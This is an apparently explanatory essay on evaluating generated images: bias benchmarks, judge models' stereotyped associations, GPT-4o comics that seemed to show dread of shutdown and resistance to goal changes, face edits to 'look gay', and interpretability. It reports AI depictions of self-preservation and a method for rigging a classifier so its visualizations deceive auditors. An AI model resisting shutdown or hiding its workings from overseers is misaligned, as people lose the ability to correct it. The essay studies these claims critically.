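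The score in *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) can reflect features of the pictures that nobody named in advance. A language model writes variations on a prompt, and CLIP measures how well each variation matches each generated picture. The score gets worse if some variations have no matching picture or some pictures match no variation. For "a photo of a nurse", Stable Diffusion 2.1 made most of its pictures greyscale, and FLUX.1 Schnell often added face masks. The method still compares the pictures with a language model's variations, which may themselves cover a narrow range.

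Cohen and colleagues tested the score by using it to rank professions and comparing the ranking with American labour statistics. The correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the method in *Stable Bias*. But they had tried three programs for matching text to pictures and chosen CLIP because it did best on this test. The other two reached 0.63 and 0.62, so the advantage over the older method may be a selection effect. More convincingly, the score indicated more bias when they raised the guidance scale and kept the same seeds, as expected from the theory of guidance.

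Tests of bias detectors can also be too easy. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that its detector found general biases 98.7% of the time, but human annotators had removed the ambiguous pictures beforehand. Researchers can't infer from this figure how well the detector would do on an unsorted collection.

### The judge's own associations

Models that label pictures have also learned from pictures and text. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, measured what four such models associate with words like "intelligent" and "criminal". The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B, any of which could be used to judge generated pictures.

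The researchers used an image generator, FLUX.1 Schnell, with ten sliders for each kind of picture. Each slider runs from 0 to 1 and controls one visible feature, such as eyeglasses or a smile. One trial works like this:

1. The program takes the current picture and selects the next slider in turn.
2. It draws a new random value for that slider and leaves the other nine as they are.
3. The generator makes a picture with the new value.
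4. The judge model sees both pictures in random order and chooses the one that better fits the word, say "intelligent".
5. The chosen picture becomes the current one.

The program runs 2,000 trials in a row. Apart from an early stretch, the slider values from these trials form a sample of what the judge associates with the word. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard method for exploring a distribution over many variables by changing one at a time.

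To see why it works, suppose that the judge gives each picture z an unknown positive weight π(z), and chooses a new picture z′ over z with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

If the program is at z with probability proportional to π(z), moves from z to z′ happen at a rate proportional to

π(z) × π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Swapping z and z′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the proportions stay the same. In the long run, the program visits each picture in proportion to its weight. If there were only two pictures and the judge chose the one with glasses three times out of four, the program would spend 75% of its time on that picture. Because a single judge makes every choice, the weights reflect that judge's preferences, at least for pictures this generator can make, whereas the end point of a picture-caption loop depends on two separately trained models.

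Cherep and colleagues tested 23 words and ran the procedure ten times for each word and judge. Their experiments took more than 2.5 million trials in total. A median slider value of 0.5 means no preference. For "intelligent", the median for eyeglasses was between 0.74 and 0.85 with all four judges, and for "fun", the median for smiling was between 0.82 and 0.87. The slider labelled "East Asian" was below 0.5 with every judge for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". For "criminal", the slider labelled "Masculine/Receding Hairline" was 0.87 with Gemini but 0.47 with Claude.

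The slider names may not describe everything the sliders change. Software chose the names by comparing pictures with a list of descriptions. The runners-up for "Eyeglasses" were four kinds of beard and stubble, so the glasses slider may also add facial hair. The separate beard slider had medians of only 0.50 to 0.59 for "intelligent", which suggests that glasses matter more. For "East Asian", the next-best description was "bloodshot eyes". A judge that penalized bloodshot eyes could push this slider down even if ethnicity didn't affect its judgments, so the result needs a test with pictures that separate the two traits.

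The size of a preference is also uncertain. A judge that always chose the picture with glasses would produce equally extreme values whether its preference was slight or strong. Gemini and Qwen rejected most of the proposed changes, and their ten runs often had not converged on the same values. For artworks, half or more of their sliders failed even a lenient test of convergence. Cherep and colleagues put more weight on directions that several judges share. The judges' rankings of the sliders correlated at 0.42 to 0.69 for words about whether a photograph was authentic, but only 0.07 to 0.30 for words about art.

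The results were flatter when the researchers asked the judges simpler questions, either to rate single pictures or to choose from pairs in which one slider varied and the other nine stayed fixed. They argue that sampling reveals associations that direct questions miss, because it also captures combinations of features, but they acknowledge that a sharper result can still be wrong.

A judge's associations can therefore be mistaken for the generator's. Suppose a judge labels 80% of people with glasses and 40% of people without them as intelligent-looking, and nothing else affects its labels. If a generator puts glasses on 70% of professors and 10% of builders, the judge will label 68% of the professors and 44% of the builders as intelligent-looking. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the glasses. The generator and the viewers may also associate glasses with intelligence, but the score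 doesn't establish that either does. It is safer to have the judge detect glasses and then ask people what the glasses suggest to them. Using a second judge helps less than it seems to, because all four judges made the same association. The judges in IMPLICIT-Bench disagreed visibly about how often a stereotype appeared, but comparing judges doesn't reveal a bias they share.

### Counting and close reading

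Researchers who distrust benchmarks have a good case, and some of the best evidence for it comes from people who build them. When Abdel Magid and colleagues studied pictures of people with a limb difference, their software found that "stick" and "shorts" often appeared together. The label "stick" was correct, but they had to look at the pictures to see that the sticks resembled branches and might be failed attempts at crutches. Their work on disability in general followed up a study in which focus groups had complained of reductive archetypes. The software could show that nearly every picture contained a wheelchair, but people had to explain why that was objectionable. Luccioni and colleagues also built tools for browsing their pictures, and noticed stereotypical Native American headdresses that no count of gender or ethnicity would have revealed.

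A score also influences what developers do. If a benchmark rewards an even mix of faces, a company can improve its score by adding words to prompts, even if the system then draws Black Vikings. Critics of benchmarks can fairly say that the score doesn't measure whether the pictures represent anybody well.

Relying on close reading has equally serious problems, starting with small samples. Suppose one prompt gives a man 60% of the time and another 80%. In grids of nine pictures each, the first prompt will produce at least as many men as the second about 24% of the time. A reader who compares two such grids therefore has a considerable chance of interpreting noise. Skill makes this worse, because a skilled reader can find a plausible reason for either result. Close reading also gives a critic who disagrees no denominator to check and no codebook to apply to new pictures.

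Close reading also leaves most pictures unseen. The ImageNet copies contained 100,000 pictures, and few people would have opened the folder for turnstiles without a reason. Nobody could read the output of even a hundred models as carefully as de Seta read one model's. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used one automated toolkit to compare more than a hundred models, at a time when Hugging Face offered about 56,000.

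On the four points that matter most to someone choosing a method, the differences are roughly these:

| | Close reading | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Can notice anything visible, but only in the pictures somebody looks at | Searches huge collections, but only for what the labels, questions or similarity measure can register |
| Precision | Poor for frequencies | Known margin of error for sampling, but not for labelling mistakes |
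| Validity | The reader can take context into account, but others cannot easily check the reading | Others can repeat the procedure, but the label may not capture what matters |
| Cost | Minutes for a grid, months for a collection like de Seta's | From a few thousand pictures to millions of trials |

Formal evaluation can take a lot of computing time and money. Cherep and colleagues ran their generator on 40 graphics processors at about 0.7 seconds per picture, so generating the pictures for 2.5 million trials would take roughly 500 hours of processor time, and querying the judges would add fees. Most questions need far less. A student could audit one attribute using two prompts and 400 pictures for each, then label 200 of those pictures by hand in an afternoon to find out how often the software is wrong.

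## Reading feelings, beliefs and intentions into pictures

A careful count can show how often a system draws a sad robot, but people may still disagree about what the sadness means. One such dispute is about GPT‑4o, the OpenAI model that gained its own image generator in March 2025. Users shared comics in which the chatbot seemed to portray its own life, often as grim. Daniel Tan and a co-author who writes as eggsyntax then ran a small experiment and reported it in *Show, not tell* (April 2025).

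### Sad comics and calm text

Tan and eggsyntax asked GPT‑4o about being shut down and had it answer either in text or as a comic. Sadness appeared in 11 of the 12 comics but in only 2 of the 12 text answers. They also asked about OpenAI changing the model's goals, and the comics showed an AI character resisting the change more often than the text answers did.

They also tried to reproduce the viral comics, but failed. A user's chat history or custom instructions could have shaped a viral comic, and people share the grimmest pictures whatever caused them. The viral comics are poor evidence of what GPT‑4o usually drew, so the argument has to rest on the controlled comparison.

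Chance is an unlikely explanation for that comparison. In total, 13 of the 24 answers were sad. Fisher's exact test asks how often so uneven a split would arise if the form of the answer made no difference. There are 2,704,156 ways to choose which 12 of the 24 answers are the comics, and in 871 of them at least 11 comics are sad:

[C(13,11) × C(11,1) + C(13,12) × C(11,0)] / C(24,12) = 871 / 2,704,156 ≈ 0.0003

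Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to about 0.0006. The calculation assumes the 24 answers were independent samples. The size of the difference is also uncertain. The true rate of sadness could be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100% for the comics, and from 2% to 48% for the text.

The comics really were sadder, and the dispute is over why. A small p-value doesn't help with that, because very different explanations can predict the same count. One model might dread being shut down and draw sadness in 90% of its comics on the subject. Another might have no such dread but have learned how comics about doomed robots usually go, and also draw sadness in 90% of them. Each would have a 38% chance of producing exactly 11 sad comics out of 12. Someone who thought the first model ten times less likely than the second before the experiment should still think so afterwards.

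### Are pictures more honest than text?

Many people who find the comics disturbing suspect that the pictures are more honest than the text. The argument has four premises:

1. GPT‑4o has a settled attitude to being shut down.
2. OpenAI's training has taught it to keep this attitude out of its written answers.
3. The same training has affected its pictures much less.
4. Where the training has little effect, the attitude determines what comes out.

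If all four are true, the comics are better evidence of the attitude than the text is.

The second premise is partly right. Companies do train chat assistants in how to talk about themselves, so calm text is weak evidence that a model has nothing to be upset about. But this training could either hide an attitude or stop the model from imitating the dread that human writers attribute to machines, and the text would look the same in both cases.

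The third premise is plausible, because the image generator was new and developers had spent years adjusting how chatbots write. Nobody outside OpenAI can check it directly.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Without the training that makes it an assistant, a model still has everything it learned from human writing and pictures, which rarely show a robot being cheerful about being switched off. Lighter training would therefore bring the comics closer to science fiction, but not necessarily to the model's own attitude. The argument also assumes the first premise. A sad comic can't establish that the model has this attitude if we must already assume it does to interpret the comic.

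The argument also relies on reading a difference between text and picture as a sign that the model is concealing something in its text. In a counterexample from *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained two models to draw invented people by name, each with a fixed set of features such as eye and hair colour. The models drew the faces accurately but described them correctly in words only about 20% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. No one had trained them to hide these features. A model may be unable to use what it learned for one kind of output when producing another.

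This result supports a weaker version of the honesty argument, because the pictures contained correct information that the text lacked. But the researchers knew it was correct because they had chosen the eye colours themselves, and there is no comparable way to check what a picture shows about how GPT‑4o feels about being shut down.

### Handwritten notes and long documents

If the training that shapes text doesn't affect pictures, resistance should appear in all kinds of pictures and be rare in text. Caleb Biddulph tested this in response to the comics study by having GPT‑4o write short "handwritten notes" as ordinary text and draw a long document as an image. Resistance also appeared in the notes, and the document sounded like the usual assistant.

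The resistance therefore varied with the kind of document rather than the medium, since it could appear in text and did not appear in every drawing. This is a serious problem for the third premise, at least as an explanation of the whole difference.

However, the experiment varied both length and intimacy, because the notes were short and personal while the document was long and presumably more formal. Length alone might matter, since a model that writes several paragraphs has more chances to return to the even-handed style it uses for most long answers, while a ten-word note may end on its first dramatic idea. Testing a long diary entry and a short office memo, each as text and as an image, would separate the effects of length and intimacy. With enough samples of each version, the same test could also show whether the medium has a smaller effect of its own.

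Three explanations compete with the idea of a real attitude. Under role-play, the model takes the request as an invitation to speak as a fictional AI. Under genre, a comic or a farewell note needs a conflict and a feeling, so the model supplies them. Under lighter safety training, the picture output lacks the restraint that developers have trained into the text. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where sadness or resistance should appear | What should remove it |
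|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Wherever the prompt invites the voice of an AI character, in any medium | Describing a character who is content to stop |
| Genre | In comics and notes about any ending, even a toaster's | Asking for a wiring diagram or a page of a manual |
| Lighter safety training | In every kind of picture, including long documents | Training the picture output as the text was trained |
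| A stable attitude | In every form, except where training hides it | Very little, unless the attitude itself changes |

Biddulph's results fit the role-play and genre explanations well. They count against lighter training as a complete explanation, but it could still contribute. A developer may have trained the model to answer questions about itself calmly, mostly using examples of long replies to direct questions. The training would then have the least effect on unusual formats, and genre would have more influence there. This would explain why comics and notes are both sadder than answers.

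The easiest control is to ask GPT‑4o for comics about a toaster on its way to the dump. If 11 of 12 showed sadness, the model's comics about itself would need no special explanation. If the toasters were cheerful, role-play and a real attitude would both remain possible, and the next test could be comics about a rival company's chatbot. If those were just as sad, the sadness would reflect how the model draws AI characters in general rather than an attitude about itself.

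A supporter of the stable-attitude hypothesis in the last row of the table can explain sad comics as candour and calm text as concealment, so neither result counts against it. To be testable, the hypothesis has to specify in advance where training hides the attitude. The claim that training hides it in text but not in pictures did so, and Biddulph's notes and document contradicted that claim.

### "Create an image of how I treat you"

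The same sort of picture became a craze in January 2026. On the 18th, a user of X told others to send ChatGPT the prompt "Create an image of how I treat you" and share the result. *How overworked is your ChatGPT?* (Gusain, 2026) describes pictures of chatbots buried in paperwork or chained to computers, and calls the results "eerily accurate". Other users got tender scenes of someone patting a small robot on the head or working beside it.

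The pictures depended partly on what users had discussed with ChatGPT before. One person who read the replies noticed that people who work with software tended to get peaceful scenes of developers at their desks, while other accounts more often got hints of violence, and concluded that the AI must have unstated motives. But memory of earlier chats can explain why the system would draw a programmer at a desk, and if the rest of the history is about everyday work, the scene will probably be calm. Testing whether courtesy matters would require giving new accounts identical tasks, worded politely for half the accounts and rudely for the other half, and having people label the robots in the pictures without knowing which wording was used.

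Some users provided the most useful control by turning memory off and removing their custom instructions. The system then had no record of how these users had treated it, which was what they were asking it to draw. Several of them still got much the same picture, a cosy scene with a friendly robot that had a screen for a face, round knobs for ears and a small body with rounded corners. The warmth was a default, so someone with a long and kind chat history who got the same robot could not tell whether the history had contributed anything.

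The wording of the prompt also affected the result. In *Ask ChatGPT to generate an image of how you have treated it*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan describes trying the prompt and getting a picture he found "utterly generic". ChatGPT gave a flattering, detailed explanation that compared the scene to patting a thinking creature on the head and connected the coffee and notebooks to Carrigan's habit of thinking aloud while writing. Carrigan then assured the chatbot that it could be "really truly honest" and asked for another picture, which showed a sceptical person with narrowed eyes watching a confused little robot surrounded by question marks. The new explanation described Carrigan as intellectually demanding rather than kind in a cuddly way.

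Carrigan's past behaviour had not changed between the two pictures. The request for honesty could explain the difference, because it implied that the first picture was too nice, and the obvious way to comply was to draw something less nice. The second picture may therefore not be a truth that politeness had held back. A new account with no history could test this. If it also got a wary user and a puzzled robot after the same assurance, the assurance would have produced them.

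Carrigan suspected that the first explanation was a rationalisation, and there is experimental support for that kind of suspicion. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compared ten vision-language models' reports of how much they depended on pictures or text with how their answers changed when the missing picture or text was restored. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition, the reports underestimated the change. The experiment used ordinary tasks, not self-portraits, but it gives no reason to accept a model's account of why it drew question marks, since that account is another output to be explained.

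Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, remarked that one might have hoped a truly well-aligned system would depend less on how a question is framed. In that discussion, prompts that seemed harmless had sometimes produced disturbing pictures and answers. Some of the proposed framing effects held up when other people tried them, but others did not.

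This worry is compatible with the sceptical reading of the pictures. If a few words turn a cuddly robot into a threatening one, neither picture shows a fixed feeling. The change could still matter if those words also altered what the system does, such as how carefully it handles a user's files. An illustrator who draws a friendly robot for one client and a menacing one for another is versatile, but an employee whose honesty varied with the phrasing of a request would be a problem. The pictures can't show which of these the system resembles. Finding out would require adding the same wordings to real tasks and checking whether the system's work changes.

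Another objection from the January discussion was that a frightened or mistreated person could not be trusted to answer truthfully about their treatment. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT may draw a cheerful robot to placate whoever asked. The objection is fair for people, whose fear we can often establish independently. Without independent evidence, it makes the pictures impossible to interpret, because a sad robot would count as evidence of mistreatment and so would a happy one, on the grounds that the mistreatment was severe enough to hide.

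### What happened when psychologists read drawings

Psychologists have long tried to learn about people's minds from their drawings. In the Draw-a-Person test, a clinician asks someone to draw a person and looks for signs of the artist's personality or illness. Karen Machover published an influential list of such signs in 1949. Large eyes were supposed to indicate suspiciousness, heavy shading to indicate aggressive impulses, and repeated erasing to indicate anxiety.

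Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb explain in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* that proponents of such tests expected drawings to get around people's conscious defences and reveal conflicts that people could not or would not report. The argument for the comics is similar, with the model's text answers treated like a guarded interview and its comics like the revealing drawings.

A review of research from 1967 to 1982 covered 30 of Machover's signs and found support for only 2. Several other results were the opposite of what Machover had predicted. Depressed people, for instance, were less likely than others to draw faces in profile. Lilienfeld and colleagues report modest, inconsistent support for some methods that score a whole drawing instead of single signs, but they found no convincing evidence that drawings add anything to information that is easier to collect.

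In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman investigated why clinicians believed in the signs. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes their experiments. The Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. Of those who replied, 91% linked unusual eyes with suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large or emphasised head with intelligence. The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people. They had assigned the statements at random, so no feature went with any symptom, but the students still reported seeing the same links as the clinicians.

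The students had no theory or years of practice to defend. The association between eyes and suspicion was enough to make them see a pattern that the drawings did not contain. Two years later, the Chapmans found a similar result with inkblot tests and supposed signs of homosexuality.

People who browse the January pictures are in much the same position as the students. Suppose that 1,000 users post a picture, that 100 of them say they are rude to ChatGPT, and that 30% of the robots look miserable whatever the user is like:

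| | Miserable robot | Contented robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rude user | 30 | 70 |
| Polite user | 270 | 630 |

Rudeness and misery are not associated here, yet the top left cell contains 30 satisfying examples of a rude user with a miserable robot. Watts and colleagues explain that people pay too much attention to this cell and neglect the other three. Posts that pair a polite user with a contented robot also seem to confirm a link between rudeness and misery, so 660 of the 1,000 posts look like support for it. Only comparing the two rows shows that the rate is the same in both.

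Experience didn't keep clinicians from misreading drawings. In one study, people tried to tell the drawings of disturbed children from those of other children. Guessing would have been right half the time. Psychologists with doctorates were right in 72% of cases, and trainees and hospital secretaries in 61%. An expert who had written two books on the test was right in 47%.

Clinicians also mistook lack of skill for illness. When art teachers rated how hard each part of the body is to draw, the harder parts tended to be the ones that clinicians took as signs of poor adjustment (a correlation of 0.53). Viewers of generated pictures can make the same mistake. Kisses in DALL·E 2's pictures looked hesitant and emotionally distant, but the model may just have been bad at drawing two mouths touching.

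Even a very strong statistical result proved unreliable. A therapist who had noticed protruding tongues in the drawings of sexually abused children went back through 15 years of drawings and found that 14 of the 43 abused children had drawn them, compared with only 2 of the 194 others. A difference like this would arise by chance far less often than the one between GPT‑4o's comics and text. Yet two other studies, which compared abused children with others at mental health clinics, found practically no difference. The therapist had tested the hypothesis on the same drawings that suggested it.

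Several studies found that children draw a bigger Santa Claus as Christmas approaches, which might show that their feelings about him have grown. But Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that children also see more pictures of Santa at that time of year, and may draw him larger and in more detail for that reason. Similarly, an image model could draw a subject large and in detail because its training data contained many pictures of it, whether or not the model has feelings about the subject.

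The comparison with clinical drawings has two limits. Nobody doubted that the patients had feelings, only that the drawings revealed them. With a chatbot, both are in question. Researchers can also test a supposed sign of feeling under better conditions than clinicians ever had, because they can ask a model for a thousand comics, erase its memory between them and change one word of the prompt at a time.

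### Faces edited to "look gay"

A belief is easier to test than a feeling, because it should affect other judgements about the same subject. The best recent example is *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), in which OpenAI's and Google's systems refused to judge sexual orientation from faces but edited faces to "look gay". The study used 1,002 faces, a third from each of three collections. Each system received eight editing requests per face, one for each combination of four racial labels with "gay" or "straight". GPT produced 6,120 of the 8,016 possible pictures, and Gemini produced 8,011.

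The direct question about orientation covered only 150 randomly chosen faces. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%.

Orientation cannot be read from a face, but there is a stereotype of how gay people look, and a caricaturist could draw it while thinking it nonsense. One of the refusals in the paper by Datta and colleagues comes close to stating both points. It mentions that a picture shows "some features often associated with the LGBTQ community" and then declines to draw a conclusion. The paper describes a tension between the systems' text, which denies that orientation is visible, and their images, which make it visible, but the two are compatible if the images show the stereotype.

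The full prompt also ruled out adding people, flags or symbols, so the systems could make the person "look gay" only by changing the face, hair, clothes or expression. In a pilot without these restrictions, the systems sometimes added a partner or a rainbow pin, which are ordinary ways to show orientation and imply nothing about faces. Datta and colleagues had a good reason for the restrictions, since a classifier could otherwise have scored well just by spotting flags. But the edits therefore show only what the systems do when they have to rely on appearance. They don't show that the systems would rely on it without the restrictions.

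The differences themselves are well supported. The classifiers that could separate the "gay" from the "straight" pictures did no better than chance when both sets came from the same instruction. Cropping the pictures to the face left their accuracy almost unchanged at 85%, so the background was not responsible. Expression was partly responsible, because GPT changed the shape of people's mouths. Accuracy fell to 72% among pictures where the mouth was open to a middling degree. Hair accounted for nearly half of what one classifier relied on in female-presenting faces, compared with about a quarter in male-presenting ones, though women's hair may just take up more of the picture. For ethical reasons, the study used no human viewers, so it doesn't establish how obvious the differences are to people.

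Two tests could help show whether the system believes the stereotype or only knows of it. The first is to add to the prompt that the picture should stay as it is if orientation does not show in a face. A system that acted consistently with its own refusals would return the face unchanged, so a changed face would favour belief. The second is to compare "a photograph of a gay accountant" with "a photograph of an accountant". If the same hair and smile appeared in the first but not the second, that would also favour belief, because the stereotype would have spread from requests for a conventional look to requests for a realistic person.

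A third kind of evidence is whether the cues affect judgements that never mention orientation. The study has some evidence of this, since the systems gave stereotypical jobs to people in the edited pictures without being told about the edit. The jobs could still reflect visible details, such as a striking jacket that suggests a character who works in fashion. KhudaBukhsh also cites a separate study of four models, with 13 experiments and nearly 8,000 trials. Those models inferred traits such as trustworthiness and competence from faces, and the inferences influenced decisions about employment and investment. That is closer to what a belief does in a person, but it concerns trustworthiness. A corresponding experiment for orientation would have to show decisions changing with the hair or the smile while everything else about the person stayed the same.

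Until then, "learned stereotype" is the safer description of the face edits. They can still do harm, because a system that can apply a stereotype on request, and writes different life stories for the edited faces, can spread the stereotype whether or not it believes it.

In the part of the study on criminal records, the results depended heavily on the exact prompt. With the first version, a classifier could tell "criminal" from "innocent" pictures about 97% of the time, largely because the systems added mugshot backgrounds and police placards. When the researchers forbade these in a similar prompt, accuracy was 77% for Gemini and 86% for GPT, with wide margins of error. A classifier could separate "gay" and "straight" faces from Qwen, an open model, as well as it could those from the commercial systems. But it had difficulty telling Qwen's "criminal" and "innocent" pictures apart, with accuracies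 of 54% and 61% for two prompts.

### Whose intention?

People who see an intention in a generated picture may be attributing it to the model, to the company that made the model, or to the society whose pictures the model learned from. Each attribution needs different evidence, and a picture alone is rarely a reason to prefer one over the others.

A model intends something if it has an aim that guides what it does in different circumstances. For GPT‑4o, the claim might be that it aims to avoid being shut down. The first requirement is that its resistance to shutdown stays stable across changes of medium, length, genre and character, and does not reverse when a user adds a word such as "honest". If rewording the prompt moves the share of pictures showing resistance from 10% to 90%, the wording explains far more than any fixed aim could. The comics have not passed this test, and Biddulph's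 long document is evidence against them.

The second requirement is that the pictures predict behaviour. A researcher could take 20 ways of framing the question, count the resisting comics under each, and then use the same framings in a simulated job where the model could interfere with its own shutdown. If the framings that produce more resisting comics also lead to more interference, the comics are informative about the model's behaviour. That would be a practical reason to take them seriously, but it would not prove a lasting aim, because a prompt that invites the model to play a rebel could affect both the drawing and the action.

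A third requirement is flexibility. A model with an aim should find another way to achieve it when the first is blocked, for instance by copying a file after losing permission to edit it. Measurements of the network's internal activity could add evidence about all three requirements.

The record also has to be complete. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares current claims about scheming AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Collaborators accused Francine Patterson, who raised the gorilla Koko, of reading too much into Koko's signs and picking the best anecdotes for the media. The field collapsed after Herbert Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, documented every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers and analysed the signs statistically. Screenshots of comics are selected examples, like the anecdotes about Koko.

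The people who develop a model can have intentions, and these leave traces other than pictures, such as written policies, instructions to the model, training choices, internal messages, and changes made after a complaint. With the first prompt about criminal records, GPT refused 79% of the requests to make someone look Black and criminal, but 17% of those to make someone look Black and innocent. This suggests that OpenAI had trained the model or its filters to avoid a racist stereotype, although the refusals don't show whether anyone had this particular request in mind. In March 2026 the web version of ChatGPT refused the edits for race and orientation, while the web version of Gemini still made them. Either a difference in policy or a difference in how well the filters worked could explain this.

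An intention may also have effects that nobody intended. Gemini's Black Vikings came from a wish for variety, not from a view about Vikings. A harmful result therefore doesn't show that anyone wanted it. Sheng and colleagues call the idyllic farms in DALL·E 3's pictures "disinformation", which implies a purpose they cannot establish from their data. They would need evidence that someone at OpenAI chose to rewrite users' prompts in order to mislead people about farming. If the company had learned of the problem and left it alone, negligence would be the fitting charge.

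January's cosy robot raises the same question on a smaller scale. Several users wondered whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to represent itself that way. A design document would answer that. Without one, researchers could ask the same system for "a robot" or for "how someone treats their home assistant". If the screen face and round ears appeared there too, the robot would be the system's general default, with no special connection to ChatGPT. If they appeared only in self-portraits, deliberate design would be more likely, though the model might instead have learned the look from other people's pictures of ChatGPT.

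A culture has conventions, and the people who made its pictures had many different aims, but it has no single intention. When critics say that a generated picture expresses a colonial or homophobic view, their claim is defensible only if it means that the image model has learned a convention that such views helped to create. The evidence would be a count of how often the convention appears in the training pictures, a matching pattern in pictures made by people, and similar results from independently developed models.

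In the edited faces, Qwen, GPT and Gemini, which come from three companies in two countries, all draw distinguishable "gay" and "straight" faces. This is what we would expect if the stereotype is widespread in the pictures that developers collect, but it is not conclusive, since the companies may have used much of the same web data or trained on one another's outputs. The models differ on criminal records, even though the stereotype of a criminal face is at least as old and as common. A stereotype's presence in the culture therefore can't fully explain whether a model draws it. The companies' choice of data, later training or editing methods must explain some of the difference, and finding out which would require comparing versions of one model that differ in a single respect.

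## Checking the reading against the model's internals

Generated pictures give only indirect evidence of what happened inside the network that produced them. Interpretability researchers examine the network itself. For the prompt "a nurse", they can test whether its internal numbers already represent a woman, and whether changing those numbers changes who appears in the picture. The two tests can give different results, because a network may carry information that it never uses to produce the image.

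Researchers call these internal numbers activations. A unit is a single artificial neuron, or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. Its activation is high when it responds strongly.

### The dumbbells that came with arms

The best-known early attempt used pictures too, but they came from a classifier, which works in the opposite direction to an image generator. It receives a picture and computes a score for each label it knows. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started with random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels so that the score for one label went up:

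x_new = x + η × ∇score(x)

Here x is the picture, ∇score(x) is the direction of change that raises the score fastest, and η is the size of the step. The method did not work well until Mordvintsev and colleagues also required the picture to share some statistics of natural images, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values. The pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

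The arms are a different kind of evidence from an image generator's default, though the two look alike. Without guidance, a generator should draw an attribute about as often as it appears in the matching training pictures. The Google procedure instead searches for the picture that scores highest for a label, so the result will contain whatever raises that score. Suppose arms appear in 20% of dumbbell photographs and 5% of all photographs. An unguided generator would draw an arm in about one dumbbell picture in five. A classifier that had learned the same frequencies would score a picture higher if it had an arm, so the optimised picture would nearly always have one, even though 80% of the dumbbell photographs did not.

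Guidance magnifies associations, so it moves a generator some way towards this kind of picture. With these frequencies, a picture with an arm is 4.75 times as likely to be a dumbbell picture as one without, since (0.20 / 0.05) / (0.80 / 0.95) = 4.75. The idealised formula then gives an arm in 20% of pictures at a guidance weight of w = 1, 54% at w = 2 and more than 99% at w = 7.

One could measure how much the arms mattered to Google's classifier by adding an arm to some photographs of dumbbells, removing it from others, and recording the change in the score. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a later test of this kind. Visualizations of many neurons together had suggested that a classifier treated noodles as a sign of a wok rather than a frying pan. To test this, the researchers added noodles to the corner of a picture, which fooled the classifier 45% of the time.

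### Feature visualization

*Feature Visualization* (2017) applies the same optimisation to single neurons and channels inside a classifier to find what each responds to. One of its examples shows how easily a single picture can mislead. The optimised picture for one unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures and penalised similarity between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was mostly a furry texture. The training photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

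Optimisation alone produces noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but resemble nothing, so researchers also require the pictures to look natural. The most realistic pictures come from adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like, but it may then be unclear which model contributed a given detail. The dumbbell pictures are fairly safe from this objection, because they were made with a rule about neighbouring pixels, which could hardly supply an arm.

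Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise a more serious objection. They altered a classifier so that its visualizations showed something unrelated while its behaviour on ordinary photographs stayed almost the same. Suppose the network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a small detector E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a picture made by optimisation, and connected three further units:

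B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, which makes B zero, so A responds to feathers exactly as F did. During the optimisation, E is 0, which makes C zero, so A equals D. Visualising A therefore produces a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues made a small change to a model's circuit that let them make a unit's visualization show any pattern they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The change relies on a detector that distinguishes photographs from the images produced while optimising a visualization. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, because the optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. When they replaced all the visualizations in the last layer, the classifier's accuracy fell only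 from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues used a second method that needed no detector. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that activate only at those higher levels. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another classifier nearly identical without changing the classifier's accuracy.

Few developers have a reason to build such a network, though Geirhos and colleagues mention a company that wants to hide something from a regulator. It matters more whether visualizations can mislead in a network that nobody has tampered with. If a visualization of "cat" explains how a network processes cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the unaltered classifier Inception-V1, using a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs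 of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored around 0, which means that the activations for a visualization of a cat were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for pizza photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and a visualization need not have a photograph's colours. A difference is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The test covered only one method and the last-layer units of one network, so a better method might pass.

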